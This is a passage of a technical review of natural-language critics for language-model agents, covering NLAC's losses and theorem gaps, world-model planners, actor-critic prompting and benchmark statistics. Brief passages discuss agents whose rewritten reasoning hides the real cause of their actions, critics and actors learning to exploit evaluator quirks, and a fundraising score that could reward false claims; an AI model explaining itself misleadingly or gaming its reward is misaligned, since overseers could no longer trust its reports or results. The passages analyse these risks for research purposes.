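- **Observed next step:** the system confirms the change and marks the order as modified.
- **Forecast from there:** the customer asks to change the lamp, the system refuses, and the task fails.
- **Target critique:** the kettle change will succeed but will block a later request, so the action is not optimal. The agent should first ask whether the customer wants any other changes.

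The refinement policy can use this advice to replace the database command with a question to the customer. A low score for submitting the change would have indicated a problem with that action, but not the question to ask instead.

The example also shows a weakness of using a single future. Many customers will want only the kettle, and their conversations will produce targets that treat submitting the change as the right action. If three customers in ten make a second request, an accurate critic will forecast trouble in about three critiques out of ten and approve the draft in the rest. Its verdict therefore depends on which kind of customer it happens to predict. An evaluator that read ten futures could weigh the occasional failure against the slight inconvenience of asking. Hong and colleagues found one future (k = 1) good enough for their tasks but note that less predictable tasks may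 need more.

### The two losses and the use of old data

Training minimises one loss for the critic and another for the agent:

L₁ = KL( target forecasts ‖ critic's forecasts )

L₂ = −log π(aʳ | s)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Because the target comes first, the loss is large when the critic gives little probability to a future that the backup produces. This pushes the critic to cover the rarer futures as well as the most common one. In the second loss, π(aʳ | s) is the probability that the agent would choose the refined action aʳ after seeing only the state s, without the first draft or the critique. The agent therefore learns to choose the action directly instead of reaching it by refinement.

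A critic that learns from targets written by the same model risks reinforcing its own mistakes. NLAC therefore uses a second copy of the model, which changes more slowly, to write the targets. After each update, the copy's weights move 0.5% of the way towards the current weights, so closing half of any gap takes about 138 updates. Hong and colleagues introduced the slow copy to prevent *generative collapse*, in which a model deteriorates by training on its own output.

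Like the ordinary Bellman equation, the first loss can use old data because the database's response to a command does not depend on which version of the agent sent it. The rest of the forecast comes from the slow copy of the model, so the target need not repeat mistakes the old agent made later in the conversation. A summary of the whole recorded attempt would include those mistakes, even if the present agent has stopped making them. In one version of NLAC, half of each training batch came from earlier attempts, which halved the number of new conversations.

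When the system draws from these old records, it favours steps where the critic's loss is high. Many actions in a failed attempt are good, such as asking for the customer's order number, and Hong and colleagues treat a high loss as a sign that the agent may have chosen poorly at that step.

Old data still has limits. The backup does not explicitly sample the agent's next action, so the forecast's accuracy is limited by how well the model predicts its own behaviour. The second loss uses critiques of actions that the current agent drafts in old situations. If the records contain no examples of those actions, the critic has to extrapolate, as PNLC's network does. The fresh half of each NLAC batch can correct some of these errors. Both versions collected new attempts throughout, so the experiments do not show how well NLAC would learn from a fixed set of records.

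Using one model for everything had another drawback. The two losses train it to forecast and to act, but the backup and the refinement rely entirely on its ability to follow prompts. As training changed the shared weights, this ability declined, and in every run the score eventually fell to zero. Hong and colleagues stopped training before the decline became noticeable. They also tried penalising the model for drifting away from its original responses to these prompts. This prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training barely improved the final results. Training the refinement policy directly improved results only marginally and took much more compute.

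### The theorem about true values

Hong and colleagues also offer a proof that NLAC's critiques contain the same information as an ordinary value function. According to their main theorem, once the critic has finished learning, there is a monotonic function g such that

Q(s, a) = g( Qᴸ(s, a) )

Here Q is the true numerical value of an action under the current policy, and Qᴸ is the critique. *Monotonic* means that a more favourable critique never corresponds to a lower true value. If the theorem holds, an agent that can tell which of two critiques is more favourable can also tell which action is better.

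The proof concerns the model's internal *representation* of a state and action, a list of numbers written Φ(s, a). A function f_M turns this list into forecasts, and a function f_Q turns it into a critique. The first assumption is that rewards are linear:

r(s) = φ(s) · w

The list φ(s) describes the features of one state, and w contains a fixed weight for each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The second assumption concerns how the language backup combines representations:

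backup forecast = f_M( φ(s) + γ E[ Φ(s′, a′) ] )

Merging two pieces of text has to have the same effect as adding the current state's features to the discounted average representation of what follows.

The proof then takes four steps. The first shows that the operation inside the brackets is a *contraction*, which means that if two candidate versions of Φ differ by at most 1, they differ by at most γ after one application of the operation, γ² after two, and so on. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, the operation leaves only one version of Φ unchanged. The second step identifies this version as the *successor features*, the expected discounted totals of the features in all future states. Third, since rewards are linear, multiplying the successor features by w gives the true value Q. The last step inverts f_Q to recover the successor features from the critique, so that g(critique) = f_Q⁻¹(critique)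 · w.

An invented calculation for the kettle order illustrates the first three steps. The first feature is 1 if the conversation has just ended with a correct order, and the second is 1 if it has just ended with a wrong one. Only a correct order earns a reward, so w is (1, 0). Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that submitting the change ends the conversation one step later, with a correct order 70% of the time. The successor features are 0.9 × (0.7, 0.3) = (0.63, 0.27), and the value is 0.63. Asking about other changes first takes one more step but leads to a correct order 95% of the time. Its successor features are 0.81 × (0.95, 0.05), or about (0.77, 0.04), and its value is about 0.77. These representations would therefore give a model enough information to rank asking above submitting.

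### Gaps in the proof

The linear-reward assumption is mild, since one of the features can simply be the reward. The assumption about the backup is much stronger. Hong and colleagues defend it by arguing that they already prompt the model to combine the next observation with the forecast. In their general description, the backup also emphasizes the immediate next state more, which would correspond to discounting, but the published prompt for τ-bench contains no instruction about emphasis. Even a perfect written summary would not show that the numbers inside the model had combined in the required way.

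Inverting f_Q also requires that different representations always produce different critiques, which neither assumption guarantees. For example, a critic could write "the customer leaves satisfied" for every state and action, and the backup could return the same sentence. The forecast then matches its target exactly, so the loss is zero. The assumption about the backup also holds, because f_M produces that sentence from any representation. But submitting the change is worth 0.63 and asking first is worth 0.77, and no function of the critique can recover both values, because the critique is the same for both actions.

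The same example shows a gap earlier in the argument, where the proof requires the representations to match but training only makes the forecasts match. The constant critic's forecasts match whatever representation it uses, so its Φ need not be the successor features. To close this gap, the proof would have to assume that f_M is reversible as well.

The theorem could still hold if full reversibility were replaced by a weaker condition, that two actions with different true values always receive different critiques. Even this condition is hard to meet when the critic gives only a "Yes" or "No" and a few sentences. The critic also samples its text, so the same action can receive a different critique each time.

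The claim that g is monotonic requires a way of ranking critiques. Hong and colleagues assume that the critiques of all possible actions in a state can be ranked, and they suggest treating more positive text as better. But this ranking may not match the actions' true values. A critic could write a different text for every action, with more negative text for better actions. The representation would then be fully recoverable from the text, and g would exist, but choosing the most positive critique would select the worst action. The proof therefore also needs to assume that sentiment rises with value, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to establish. The introduction to the latest version of the paper mentions an order-preservation assumption, but the appendix with the proof never states it.

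Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to ensure in practice and describe their main contribution as a connection between predicting the future in text and learning better values. The proof supports a version of that connection. If the backup combines representations as assumed and different representations produce different forecasts, the model will hold enough information to calculate the true values. The proof does not establish whether the model's critiques express that information, so Hong and colleagues test this by converting critiques into estimated chances of success and comparing these with real outcomes.

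A second theorem is that repeated rounds of evaluation and refinement lead to the best possible policy. It depends on the first theorem and assumes that the refined action always receives a critique at least as favorable as the draft's. Hong and colleagues call this assumption strong, and a model that misunderstands a critique can easily violate it.

The assumption is also too weak to support the conclusion. A refinement policy that always returns the draft unchanged satisfies it, since every action is at least as good as itself, but an agent using that policy never improves. In the kettle case, an agent that started by submitting the change would keep doing so, although asking first is worth more. To guarantee the best policy, refinement would have to find a strictly better action whenever one exists. Hong and colleagues expect refinement to approach the best action as the number of rounds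 grows without limit, but their experiments used one round, with a prompt that allows the model to copy its draft if it judges the draft optimal.

### Rewriting the model's reasoning

NLAC is harder to apply to language models that write a long chain of reasoning before every answer, such as QwQ-32B, one of the two models that Hong and colleagues trained. When QwQ-32B writes a target critique, it has already read the next observation and sometimes the final score, so its reasoning is likely to mention them. The critic has to produce the same critique without that information. If it trained on the original reasoning, it would learn to cite things it had not seen, such as a customer's reply.

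NLAC therefore has the model rewrite the reasoning before training on it. The model is prompted to remove references to the known outcome and to present the outcome as something inferred from the conversation so far. For example, instead of stating that an event will happen, the model should "say that you believe it will happen". The program then replaces the original reasoning with the rewritten version and keeps the critique.

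The refinement policy goes through the same process. Its reasoning refers to the first draft and the critique, which the trained agent will not see, so a second prompt is used to rewrite the reasoning. The new version justifies the revised action from the latest customer or database response, "as if the revised action were your first attempt".

The Breakthrough critic from NLRL shows the problem that this rewriting addresses. It was asked to evaluate a single board position, but it justified its recommended move by citing "the look-ahead variations". Such variations appear in the prompts that produce the training targets, and the critic had apparently learned to refer to them even when it was given none.

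The rewriting makes the training examples usable, but their reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In the kettle case, the model could get the second request from the log, but the rewritten version might instead explain that customers who change one item often want to change another. That may be true and even useful to learn, but the forecast didn't come from it. If nothing in the conversation hinted at a second request, the model would have to make up a reason or give a forecast with no grounds for it. Training on many such examples could teach a critic to write as though it had inferred things that nobody could have known.

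The trained agent writes its reasoning before its action, and the reasoning may well influence what it does. But it learned to explain its actions from texts written after the answer was fixed, with the critique that prompted the change deliberately left out. An agent that asks the customer about other changes might explain that this is polite, when it learned to ask because the critic forecast that orders would be refused. An auditor would therefore need other evidence, such as whether the agent's choice changes when the auditor removes the one-modification rule from its instructions.

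## Critics built from simulations, expert examples or joint training

PNLC and NLAC learn to forecast outcomes from records of an agent's actions and their results. Other critics judge a plan by its simulated results, imitate advice from a model that was given the solution, or learn from whether their advice improves the agent's work.

### Ranking imagined futures

A *world model* predicts how actions change a situation. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) trained one to describe the rest of an activity in text from the start of a video. Given a goal such as cooking tomatoes and eggs, their model (VLWM) lists actions and the expected result of each. After the step of preheating the skillet, it adds that the skillet has gone from cold to hot and is ready for the eggs. The training data included plans that other models had written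 from about 180,000 instructional and first-person videos.

VLWM can use the first plan it writes, or it can write 20 plans with their predicted results and have a separate critic give each one a *cost*, which should be low if the results lead to the goal. The program then keeps the plan with the lowest cost. The critic's only feedback is this number, and VLWM never rewrites a plan.

Nobody had to label the plans as good or bad, because Chen and colleagues made bad ones by damaging good ones. They took part of a real plan (the base) and added either the correct next steps or steps from an unrelated task. They also shuffled the base's steps. The critic trains to satisfy these ranking constraints:

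C_good < C_base < C_bad

C_base < C_shuffled

Suppose the base is to crack the eggs, whisk them and heat the pan. Adding "pour in the eggs" should lower the cost, and adding "pump up the tyre" should raise it. Whisking the eggs before cracking them should also cost more than the base. For each pair of plans, training minimises

L = max(0, 1 + C_better − C_worse)² + 0.01 × (C_better² + C_worse²)

The first term disappears only when the worse plan costs at least 1 more than the better one. If the costs are 0.2 and 0.5, the term is (1 + 0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.49, and training pushes them further apart. The second term keeps the costs close to zero, since the ranking alone would allow them to drift up or down together. (The published formula has a minus sign before the first term. This would reward wrong rankings, so it is probably a misprint.)

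These constraints are easy to produce but crude. A shuffled plan can be as good as the original if, for example, it only swaps chopping the onions with chopping the tomatoes. Steps from an unrelated task are also much easier to spot than the mistakes a competent planner makes, such as cooking at the wrong temperature. Chen and colleagues added pairs of preferred and rejected answers from other datasets, which may teach the critic some finer distinctions.

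To test the whole system, five people made 550 comparisons between plans from different sources, and Chen and colleagues converted their choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. VLWM's lowest-cost plans were rated 1261, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, at 1099. A second version of VLWM was rated 992. Chen and colleagues present the difference between the two versions as a 27% improvement over using the first plan, but they describe the second version as picking the plan with the highest cost. If that description is right, the gap of 269 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of direct comparisons, is between the lowest-cost and highest-cost plans. That would be good evidence that the costs track human preferences, but it would overstate the benefit of adding the critic to a planner that would otherwise use its first plan.

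Chen and colleagues also tested the critic alone, on complete plans followed by irrelevant steps. The critic had to give its lowest cost exactly where the real plan ended. It succeeded on 96.9% of plans in VLWM's own format but only 50.0% of plans from an outside collection, where guessing would have scored 12%. The outside plans may have been harder because they listed actions without their results. Removing the results from VLWM's plans lowered accuracy to 88.1% overall, and from 90.1% to 64.0% on a set of first-person kitchen videos. In another test, the critic had to pick the correctly ordered plan from four. It was right 45.4% of the time, a record for that benchmark but not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

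The main weakness of this approach is that the critic relies on written results. If VLWM wrongly predicts that the pan will be hot, the critic evaluates the plan as if the pan were hot and cannot detect the error.

### One model as planner, simulator and judge

LAC, or LLM-based Actor-Critic, also uses simulated futures but does not require a specially trained critic. Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, had a small language model propose several actions and imagine the next few steps after each. The model then judges each action, but the program ignores any score it might write and reads the probabilities it assigns to the words "GOOD" and "BAD":

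Q = log( P(GOOD) / P(BAD) )

Dong and colleagues chose this method because scores that a model writes out can change with the wording of the prompt. The program combines Q with the actor's original preferences:

new preference ∝ actor's probability × exp(αQ)

This formula exactly solves the trade-off between a high average Q and staying close to the actor's original choices, as measured by KL divergence. The constant α sets the critic's influence, which ranges from none at zero to full control at very large values.

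In an example with invented numbers, an agent looking for an egg gives a probability of 0.6 to checking the fridge and 0.3 to checking the worktop. The critic's probabilities for "GOOD" and "BAD" are 0.4 and 0.6 for the fridge, and 0.8 and 0.2 for the worktop. With α at 1, the fridge scores 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) = 0.4 and the worktop scores 0.3 × (0.8/0.2) = 1.2, so the agent checks the worktop. With α at 0.1, the scores are about 0.58 and 0.34, so it checks the fridge.

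Dong and colleagues tested LAC with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, it beat every other method they tried with the same models, including ReAct and the tree search of Zhou and colleagues. In most settings it also beat ReAct with GPT-4. Performance fell when they removed the critic, let the critic decide alone, or removed the imagined steps.

The critic's scores tended to rise during successful attempts and fall during failed ones, with average correlations of 0.34 and −0.41 between score and step number. This suggests that the scores reflect how well a task is going, but it doesn't necessarily show that the critic can rank two actions available at the same step. The final choice differed from the actor's top choice in about 21% of decisions. Since the correct action at each step is unknown, it is unclear how many of those changes were improvements.

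*SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues) puts the same three roles inside a Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, one language model proposes a step as the planner, writes a plausible result as the simulator and scores the step as the critic. The reward is an equal mix of the critic's score and a basic check that the step is valid. The program adds this reward to the totals of all earlier steps on the branch, which makes the search more likely to return there. The agent's feedback is a number that directs the search, as in LAC, and the critic gives no advice on how to rewrite a step.

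The test tasks involved planning a series of calls to software tools. Zhang and colleagues first ran a simple step-by-step prompt, then gave each search method the tasks that the prompt had failed to solve. On tasks using a set of everyday services, total accuracy with Llama 4 Maverick reached 83.6% for SPIRAL and 67.4% for the tree search of Zhou and colleagues. With Qwen 2.5 72B, for which these tasks were fairly easy, the figures were 99.7% and 96.5%.

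Zhang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. With Llama 3.3 70B on tasks involving tools from the machine-learning site Hugging Face, the full system scored 97.4%. Replacing the critic's score with the same reward for every step lowered this to 89.1%, about the same as standard tree search. Removing the simulator, which left the critic without simulated results to evaluate, lowered it to 69.5%, much worse than a search with no critic. On the everyday services, however, removing the critic lowered the score by ten points and removing the simulator by only about five, so the relative importance of the two components depends on the task.

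Both LAC and SPIRAL can run on a single model, which makes them easy to set up but lets the same mistake affect planning, simulation and evaluation. If the model wrongly predicts that a weather tool will return next week's forecast, it may plan to use the tool that way, simulate a successful call and then approve the plan.

### Learning from a teacher with the solution

In *Critique-Guided Improvement* (CGI), the critic learns from expert solutions. At every step, the actor proposes five actions, the critic writes a critique of each, and the actor reads all five critiques before choosing what to do. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests CGI on WebShop; ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments; and TextCraft, in which the agent follows Minecraft recipes.

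A critique begins with an assessment of the action on three dimensions:

- **Contribution:** whether the action helps with the task.
- **Feasibility:** whether the environment allows it.
- **Efficiency:** whether it avoids unnecessary steps.

The critic then grades the action from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggests a revision. For example, if an agent has to boil water and proposes to switch on an empty stove, the critic might call the action relevant and allowed but premature, grade it "Neutral" and suggest filling a pot first.

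GPT-4 wrote the training critiques with access to an expert's complete solution. Yang and colleagues kept only the critiques from attempts that fully succeeded, and trained Llama 3 8B to write the same critiques without the solution. Like NLAC's critic, Llama 3 8B may therefore learn to write critiques that are more confident than its information justifies.

The table gives average scores across the three environments. Both actors are versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them already trained on expert solutions.

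| Source of feedback | Original actor | Actor trained on expert solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.65 | 51.66 |
| The actor itself | 10.19 | 34.13 |
| A trained model that gives only numbers | 23.64 | 56.08 |
| GPT-4o | 32.28 | 54.04 |
| The trained critic | 61.44 | 62.21 |

Self-criticism made both actors worse, while the trained critic raised the original actor's score almost fivefold. The trained critic also helped far more than GPT-4o did, but it had the advantage of having learned from solutions to these kinds of task. Training the actor directly on expert solutions raised its score from 12.65 to 51.66 without a critic. Much of the critic's benefit may therefore come from telling a weak actor what an expert would do next, rather than from judging plans well.

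The critic raised the trained actor's average score by about ten points but slightly lowered its WebShop score, from 76.12 to 74.68. GPT-4o's advice lowered the WebShop score to 55.65. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trained actor had become worse at using criticism, so they added a second stage to teach this skill. The actor attempts tasks with the critic's help, and its successful attempts become training data that includes each critique and the action that followed it. They repeated this for three rounds and retrained the original model on the new data each time to avoid overfitting.

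The final actor, still with the critic's help, averaged 74.20, compared with 58.21 for an actor that trained on its own successes without critiques. Almost all of the difference came from ScienceWorld (78.43 against 41.42) and TextCraft (68 against 55), and the CGI actor was slightly worse on WebShop. Leaving the pairs of critiques and actions out of the first round cut that round's average from 68.50 to 50.37, so practice at following advice seems to have mattered a great deal. The ScienceWorld score may be inflated, because Yang and colleagues drew 350 training tasks from that game's test set, and some of these may overlap with the 200 tasks they used for evaluation.

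The method's main limitation is that it needs expert solutions. A recipe has a correct sequence of steps, but an appeal that persuaded one donor may be the wrong example to follow with another.

### Rewarding advice that works

A critic doesn't need expert solutions if it learns from the effect of its own advice. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), an early example, trained a small critic to write feedback for GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size, and left GPT-3 unchanged. The critic earned a higher reward when GPT-3's revised answer was closer to the correct one.

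One of the tasks Akyürek and colleagues used was alphabetizing lists of words. GPT-3 got 63.7% right on its first attempt. Feedback from a critic that had only imitated sample critiques reduced this to 38.9%, probably because the samples described artificial errors unlike GPT-3's own. Training the critic further on the results of its advice raised accuracy to 66.1%. But the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" achieved 65.9%, so the trained critic was barely better than that instruction in a single round. Correct critiques raised accuracy to 75.9%, which shows that GPT-3 could use better advice. The researchers also warned of *semantic drift*, in which the critic's text loses its ordinary meaning because the reward depends only on the result, but they saw little sign of it in their samples.

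GPT-3 stayed the same throughout that experiment. If the actor is learning too, its mistakes change, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, argue that a fixed critic then becomes *stale*. A beginner at online shopping may need to hear that it should open a product page before buying, whereas a better agent may need to notice that it chose the wrong size. Their method, ECHO, updates both models together:

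1. The actor attempts a task and receives a score between 0 and 1 from the environment.
2. The critic reads the attempt and the score, and writes eight separate critiques.
3. The actor makes eight new attempts, each with one of the critiques in its prompt.
4. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above the group's average, and the critic more likely to repeat the critiques that led to them.

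The last step uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method for training language models by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. If the first attempt scored s₀ and the new one scored s₁, the critic's reward is

r = ln( (1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁) )

Li and colleagues designed this formula to give more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. But GRPO compares the eight critiques of a single attempt, which all share the same starting score s₀, so s₀ cancels out. The formula then only widens the gap in reward between very good second attempts and perfect ones. This still seems to help, since using the plain difference in scores reduced the WebShop result from 90.03 to 86.69.

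To test the need for joint training, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a critic that never changed. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters, including its performance on DeepSearch, a set of questions that require several rounds of searching:

| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with no critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
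| Frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Actor and critic updated together | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

Joint training scored highest in every test, while using a frozen critic was worse than having no critic on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen critic was worse only on ScienceWorld, where it scored 72.19, compared with 81.24 without a critic. Joint training took 11% to 25% longer than GRPO alone.

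Some of the evidence is consistent with staleness. During joint training, the share of WebShop critiques that gave only general advice fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The frozen critic also did well on WebShop at first and fell behind later. But it appears to have been the original model, with no training as a critic, so its poor results could reflect a lack of skill as well as a failure to keep up. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train a critic successfully, freeze it, and test whether its usefulness declines as the actor improves.

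Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) came closer to this test in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, which used writing and research tasks with no objective score. The actor did better with a critic that kept learning than with a fixed critic trained with the same reward. Joint training raised the actor's score on WritingBench from 72.33 to 76.72.

Kim and colleagues' reward also addresses a problem with ECHO's, which credits a critique whenever the next attempt scores higher, even if the actor ignored the advice. They gave a judge model the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision, and had it assess whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this reward was more useful than a 120-billion-parameter critic without that training.

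In a separate experiment, larger critics wrote critiques that a judge considered better, but these produced little extra improvement, on average, when the same actor revised its work. Larger actors improved more after reading the same critiques. A correct critique may be of little use if it is too difficult for the actor to apply.

Joint training depends entirely on the final score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the score is noisy or biased, the critic may learn to exploit the evaluator's quirks, and the actor may learn to do the same. The risk is greater in Kim and colleagues' setting, where the score is a language model's judgment.

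### A simulator, a teacher or a score

The choice between these critics depends largely on what is available for the task. Simulation suits cooking and software tools, whose results are fairly predictable and easy to describe. It is less suited to appealing to a donor with hidden doubts, because a simulator that always predicts polite interest would make every appeal look promising. Expert examples are useful where someone has already solved similar tasks, but a critic built from them tends to miss what the expert missed, and it may add little once the actor has learned the same solutions.

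Joint training needs no teacher, and a donation provides an exact score. It does not generally need a simulator either, but ECHO makes nine attempts at each training task, so training on donations would require realistic simulated donors. The score would also have to measure more than the money raised, or it could reward a critic for recommending false claims or appeals to guilt that worked.

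## What the benchmark comparisons show

PNLC, NLAC and NLRL all did well in their developers' own tests. These tests compare whole systems that differ in their language models, training data and computing time as well as their critics, so a higher score is only partial evidence that a critic helped.

### PNLC against prompting and search

Hong and colleagues tested PNLC with GPT-4 as the agent. In WebShop, the agent received 100 shopping instructions held out from the training data, and a purchase counted as a success only if it met every condition. In Avalon, it played Merlin, whose side needed to complete three of five missions. In the donation task, it had up to ten turns with the simulated sceptic, played by GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues simulated the donors because the amount a real person gives is a very noisy signal.

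The baselines included ReAct, the tree search of Zhou and colleagues, and one specialised search method for each task: Agent Q for shopping, Strategist for Avalon and GDP-Zero for persuasion. Each search method ran with either 5 or 30 simulations.

| Method | Shopping success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Reflexion | 29% | 26% | $0.54 |
| Tree search, 5 simulations | 28% | 22% | $0.52 |
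| Tree search, 30 simulations | 44% | 38% | $0.78 |
| Specialised search, 5 simulations | 35% | 31% | $0.47 |
| Specialised search, 30 simulations | 48% | 42% | $0.74 |
| PNLC | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

PNLC came first in Avalon and donations and tied with Agent Q in shopping. On WebShop's other measure, which gives partial credit for a similar product, PNLC scored 78.2 and Agent Q 77.1. In Avalon, ReAct won about as often as the simple Merlin in the training records, which shows how hard the game was for GPT-4 without help.

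### How much 100 runs can show

Each figure in the table is an average over 100 test runs, so luck could account for some of the differences. If two methods have success rates p₁ and p₂ over n independent runs each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

In Avalon, PNLC led ReAct by 26 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.00249 + 0.00166) = 0.064, or 6.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 13 to 39 points, so PNLC was clearly better than ReAct in this game.

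The five-point lead over Strategist is much weaker evidence. Its standard error is 7.0 points, and the interval runs from about −9 to +19. If the two methods were equally good, about half of such experiments would show a gap of at least five points either way. Detecting a true five-point difference with 80% probability would require about 1,500 games per method.

The shopping results follow the same pattern. PNLC leads ReAct by 21 points, or about three standard errors, but it leads the longer tree search by four points, only about half a standard error. If every method received the same 100 instructions, comparing their scores on each instruction might be more precise, but Hong and colleagues published only averages.

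The spread of the donations is unpublished, but the $2 limit on donations restricts it. The spread would be greatest if every donor gave either nothing or $2. In that case, PNLC's lead of $0.33 over ReAct would still be about 2.5 standard errors, but its lead of $0.09 over tree search would be only about 0.65. The lead over tree search would be convincing only if the standard deviation of individual donations was below about $0.32.

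These calculations account for chance variation in the test runs but not in training. A second critic trained on the same records might be better or worse, and Hong and colleagues do not report training more than one per task.

### Time per decision

The case for PNLC is stronger on speed. It performed roughly as well as the versions of Agent Q and Strategist that ran 30 search simulations, in about a tenth of the time. PNLC took 5 seconds per shopping decision, compared with 46 for Agent Q, and 6 seconds per decision in Avalon, compared with 62 for Strategist. With only five simulations, Agent Q and Strategist needed about as much computation as PNLC but scored lower, Agent Q by 13 points (1.9 standard errors) and Strategist by 16 points (2.4 standard errors).

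The decision times exclude preparation. PNLC first needed thousands of recorded attempts at each task, which a language model had to summarise and embed. This work makes sense for an agent that will perform the same task many times. For a single negotiation, simulating a few dozen continuations could take less work than building a critic.

### Different models and different data

The comparison with conventional reinforcement learning is hard to interpret because Hong and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The method, ArCHer, trains the language model itself using a numerical critic. Its better version succeeded in 32% of shopping tasks, won 19% of Avalon games and raised $0.36 per donor. Hong and colleagues attribute these poor results to GPT-2, a weaker model that often produced nonsensical or off-topic replies. Agent Q also has to change the model's parameters, so they ran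 it on Mixtral-7B, a medium-sized open model. They call the use of different models a limitation.

GPT-2 trained on the shopping task did at least as well as GPT-4 with ReAct, which succeeded 27% of the time. Experience of a task can evidently make up for a much weaker model. PNLC had such experience in its records, while ReAct, Reflexion and the general tree search did not, so some of its lead over them may come simply from having the data. A fairer test of the critic would give GPT-4 the same records in a simpler form, for example by putting the most similar past attempts in its prompt.

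### PNLC without goals or refinement

Hong and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of PNLC. In one, the agent read a single number, the predicted chance of success at the task, instead of the named futures before revising its thought. In the other, the agent wrote five thoughts and chose one instead of refining its thought.

| Version | Shopping success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
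| ReAct, for comparison | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| PNLC with a single success score | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| PNLC with selection | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| Full PNLC | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

When the critic gave only a single success score instead of descriptions, the agent lost its entire gain over ReAct in shopping and donations, and 22 of the 26 points it had gained in Avalon. Hong and colleagues conclude that the agent needs the descriptions to use the critic well. This is plausible, since the agent can't tell from a low chance of success what to change.

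But the single-score network may also have made less accurate predictions, because the records contained few successes to learn from, whereas training on named goals can also use failed conversations. Hong and colleagues do not report either network's accuracy, so the test may partly compare a well-trained critic with a poorly trained one.

The selection version also removed most of the gain, but it does not isolate the effect of refinement. The agent itself chose among the five thoughts, and the published description does not make clear whether it had access to the critic's scores. The selection version's results were close to those of another rival, Self-Plan, in which GPT-4 chose from ten of its own proposals with no trained critic. Self-Plan succeeded in 28% of shopping tasks, won 27% of Avalon games and raised $0.55. The selecting agent therefore either had no access to the scores or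 gained little from them. A proper test of refinement would require the same network to score all five thoughts and the program to pick the best by a fixed rule.

Neither version keeps the named futures while removing the trained network. To test whether the network's forecasts matter, an experiment could give the agent the same four futures with no scores, or with the scores shuffled among them. If the agent then did as well as full PNLC, the benefit would come from imagining what might go wrong, and the network would be unnecessary. This is the most important comparison missing from the PNLC experiments.

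### NLAC on longer tasks

Hong and colleagues compared NLAC more evenly with other methods by training the same two models with every method. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and QwQ-32B is a larger one from March 2025 that writes out long reasoning. The customer-service agents trained on 2,500 retail scenarios from τ-bench. The tests used 500 new retail scenarios and 500 airline scenarios, a subject the training did not cover. GPT-5 simulated the customers.

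In Twenty Questions, the agent must identify a hidden object by asking up to 20 questions. It trained on 1,000 objects and was tested on 500 others, with GPT-5 answering the questions and judging the final guess. The mathematics test used 500 competition problems from the hardest level of a standard collection.

The main baselines were GRPO and *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an older method that uses a numerical value function to estimate whether an attempt went better than expected. The table gives success rates, in percent, averaged over three training runs, with Qwen2.5-7B first and QwQ-32B second.

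| Training method | Retail | Airline | Twenty Questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 52 | 14 / 41 | 17.2 / 24.0 | 52.3 / 73.4 |
| GRPO | 32 / 49 | 11 / 39 | 18.4 / 25.6 | 52.5 / 71.8 |
| NLRL | 25 / 44 | 16 / 31 | 25.8 / 31.8 | 53.4 / 71.5 |
| NLAC with selection | 29 / 51 | 19 / 36 | 24.2 / 31.4 | 56.4 / 71.2 |
| NLAC | 42 / 56 | 22 / 43 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 56.2 / 72.7 |
| NLAC, half old data | 39 / 58 | 21 / 41 | 26.4 / 30.8 | 53.2 / 71.9 |

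NLAC's clearest success was in retail with the small model, where it led GRPO by ten points. The difference between two single runs on 500 scenarios would have a standard error of about three points. Averaging three runs reduces this somewhat, depending on how much the runs varied. With QwQ-32B, NLAC led PPO by only four points in retail and two in airline, so that lead is much less certain.

Hong and colleagues report a 30% relative gain over standard reinforcement learning in retail and Twenty Questions. That matches the small model's result in retail, where its success rate rose from 32% to 42%. The larger model's relative gain in retail was about 8%, or 12% for the version that reused old data. A critic may help a stronger model less, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in training as well as size.

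In Twenty Questions, NLAC and NLRL performed almost equally well, and both did much better than PPO and GRPO. One published example shows how a critique can help. The hidden object was a raisin, and the agent had established that it was a fruit, not red and often found in salads. The agent was about to ask whether the object was green. The critique predicted that this would lead to a slow search through colours and recommended asking about taste or size. The agent instead asked whether the object was common in fruit salad, which moved it away from colours but only loosely followed the advice.

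In retail, however, NLRL, which uses text feedback, scored below both PPO and GRPO with each model. This version of NLRL had no trained critic. It summarised four fresh attempts in the prompt and then compared several actions, so its scores are weak evidence of how a fully trained NLRL critic would perform.

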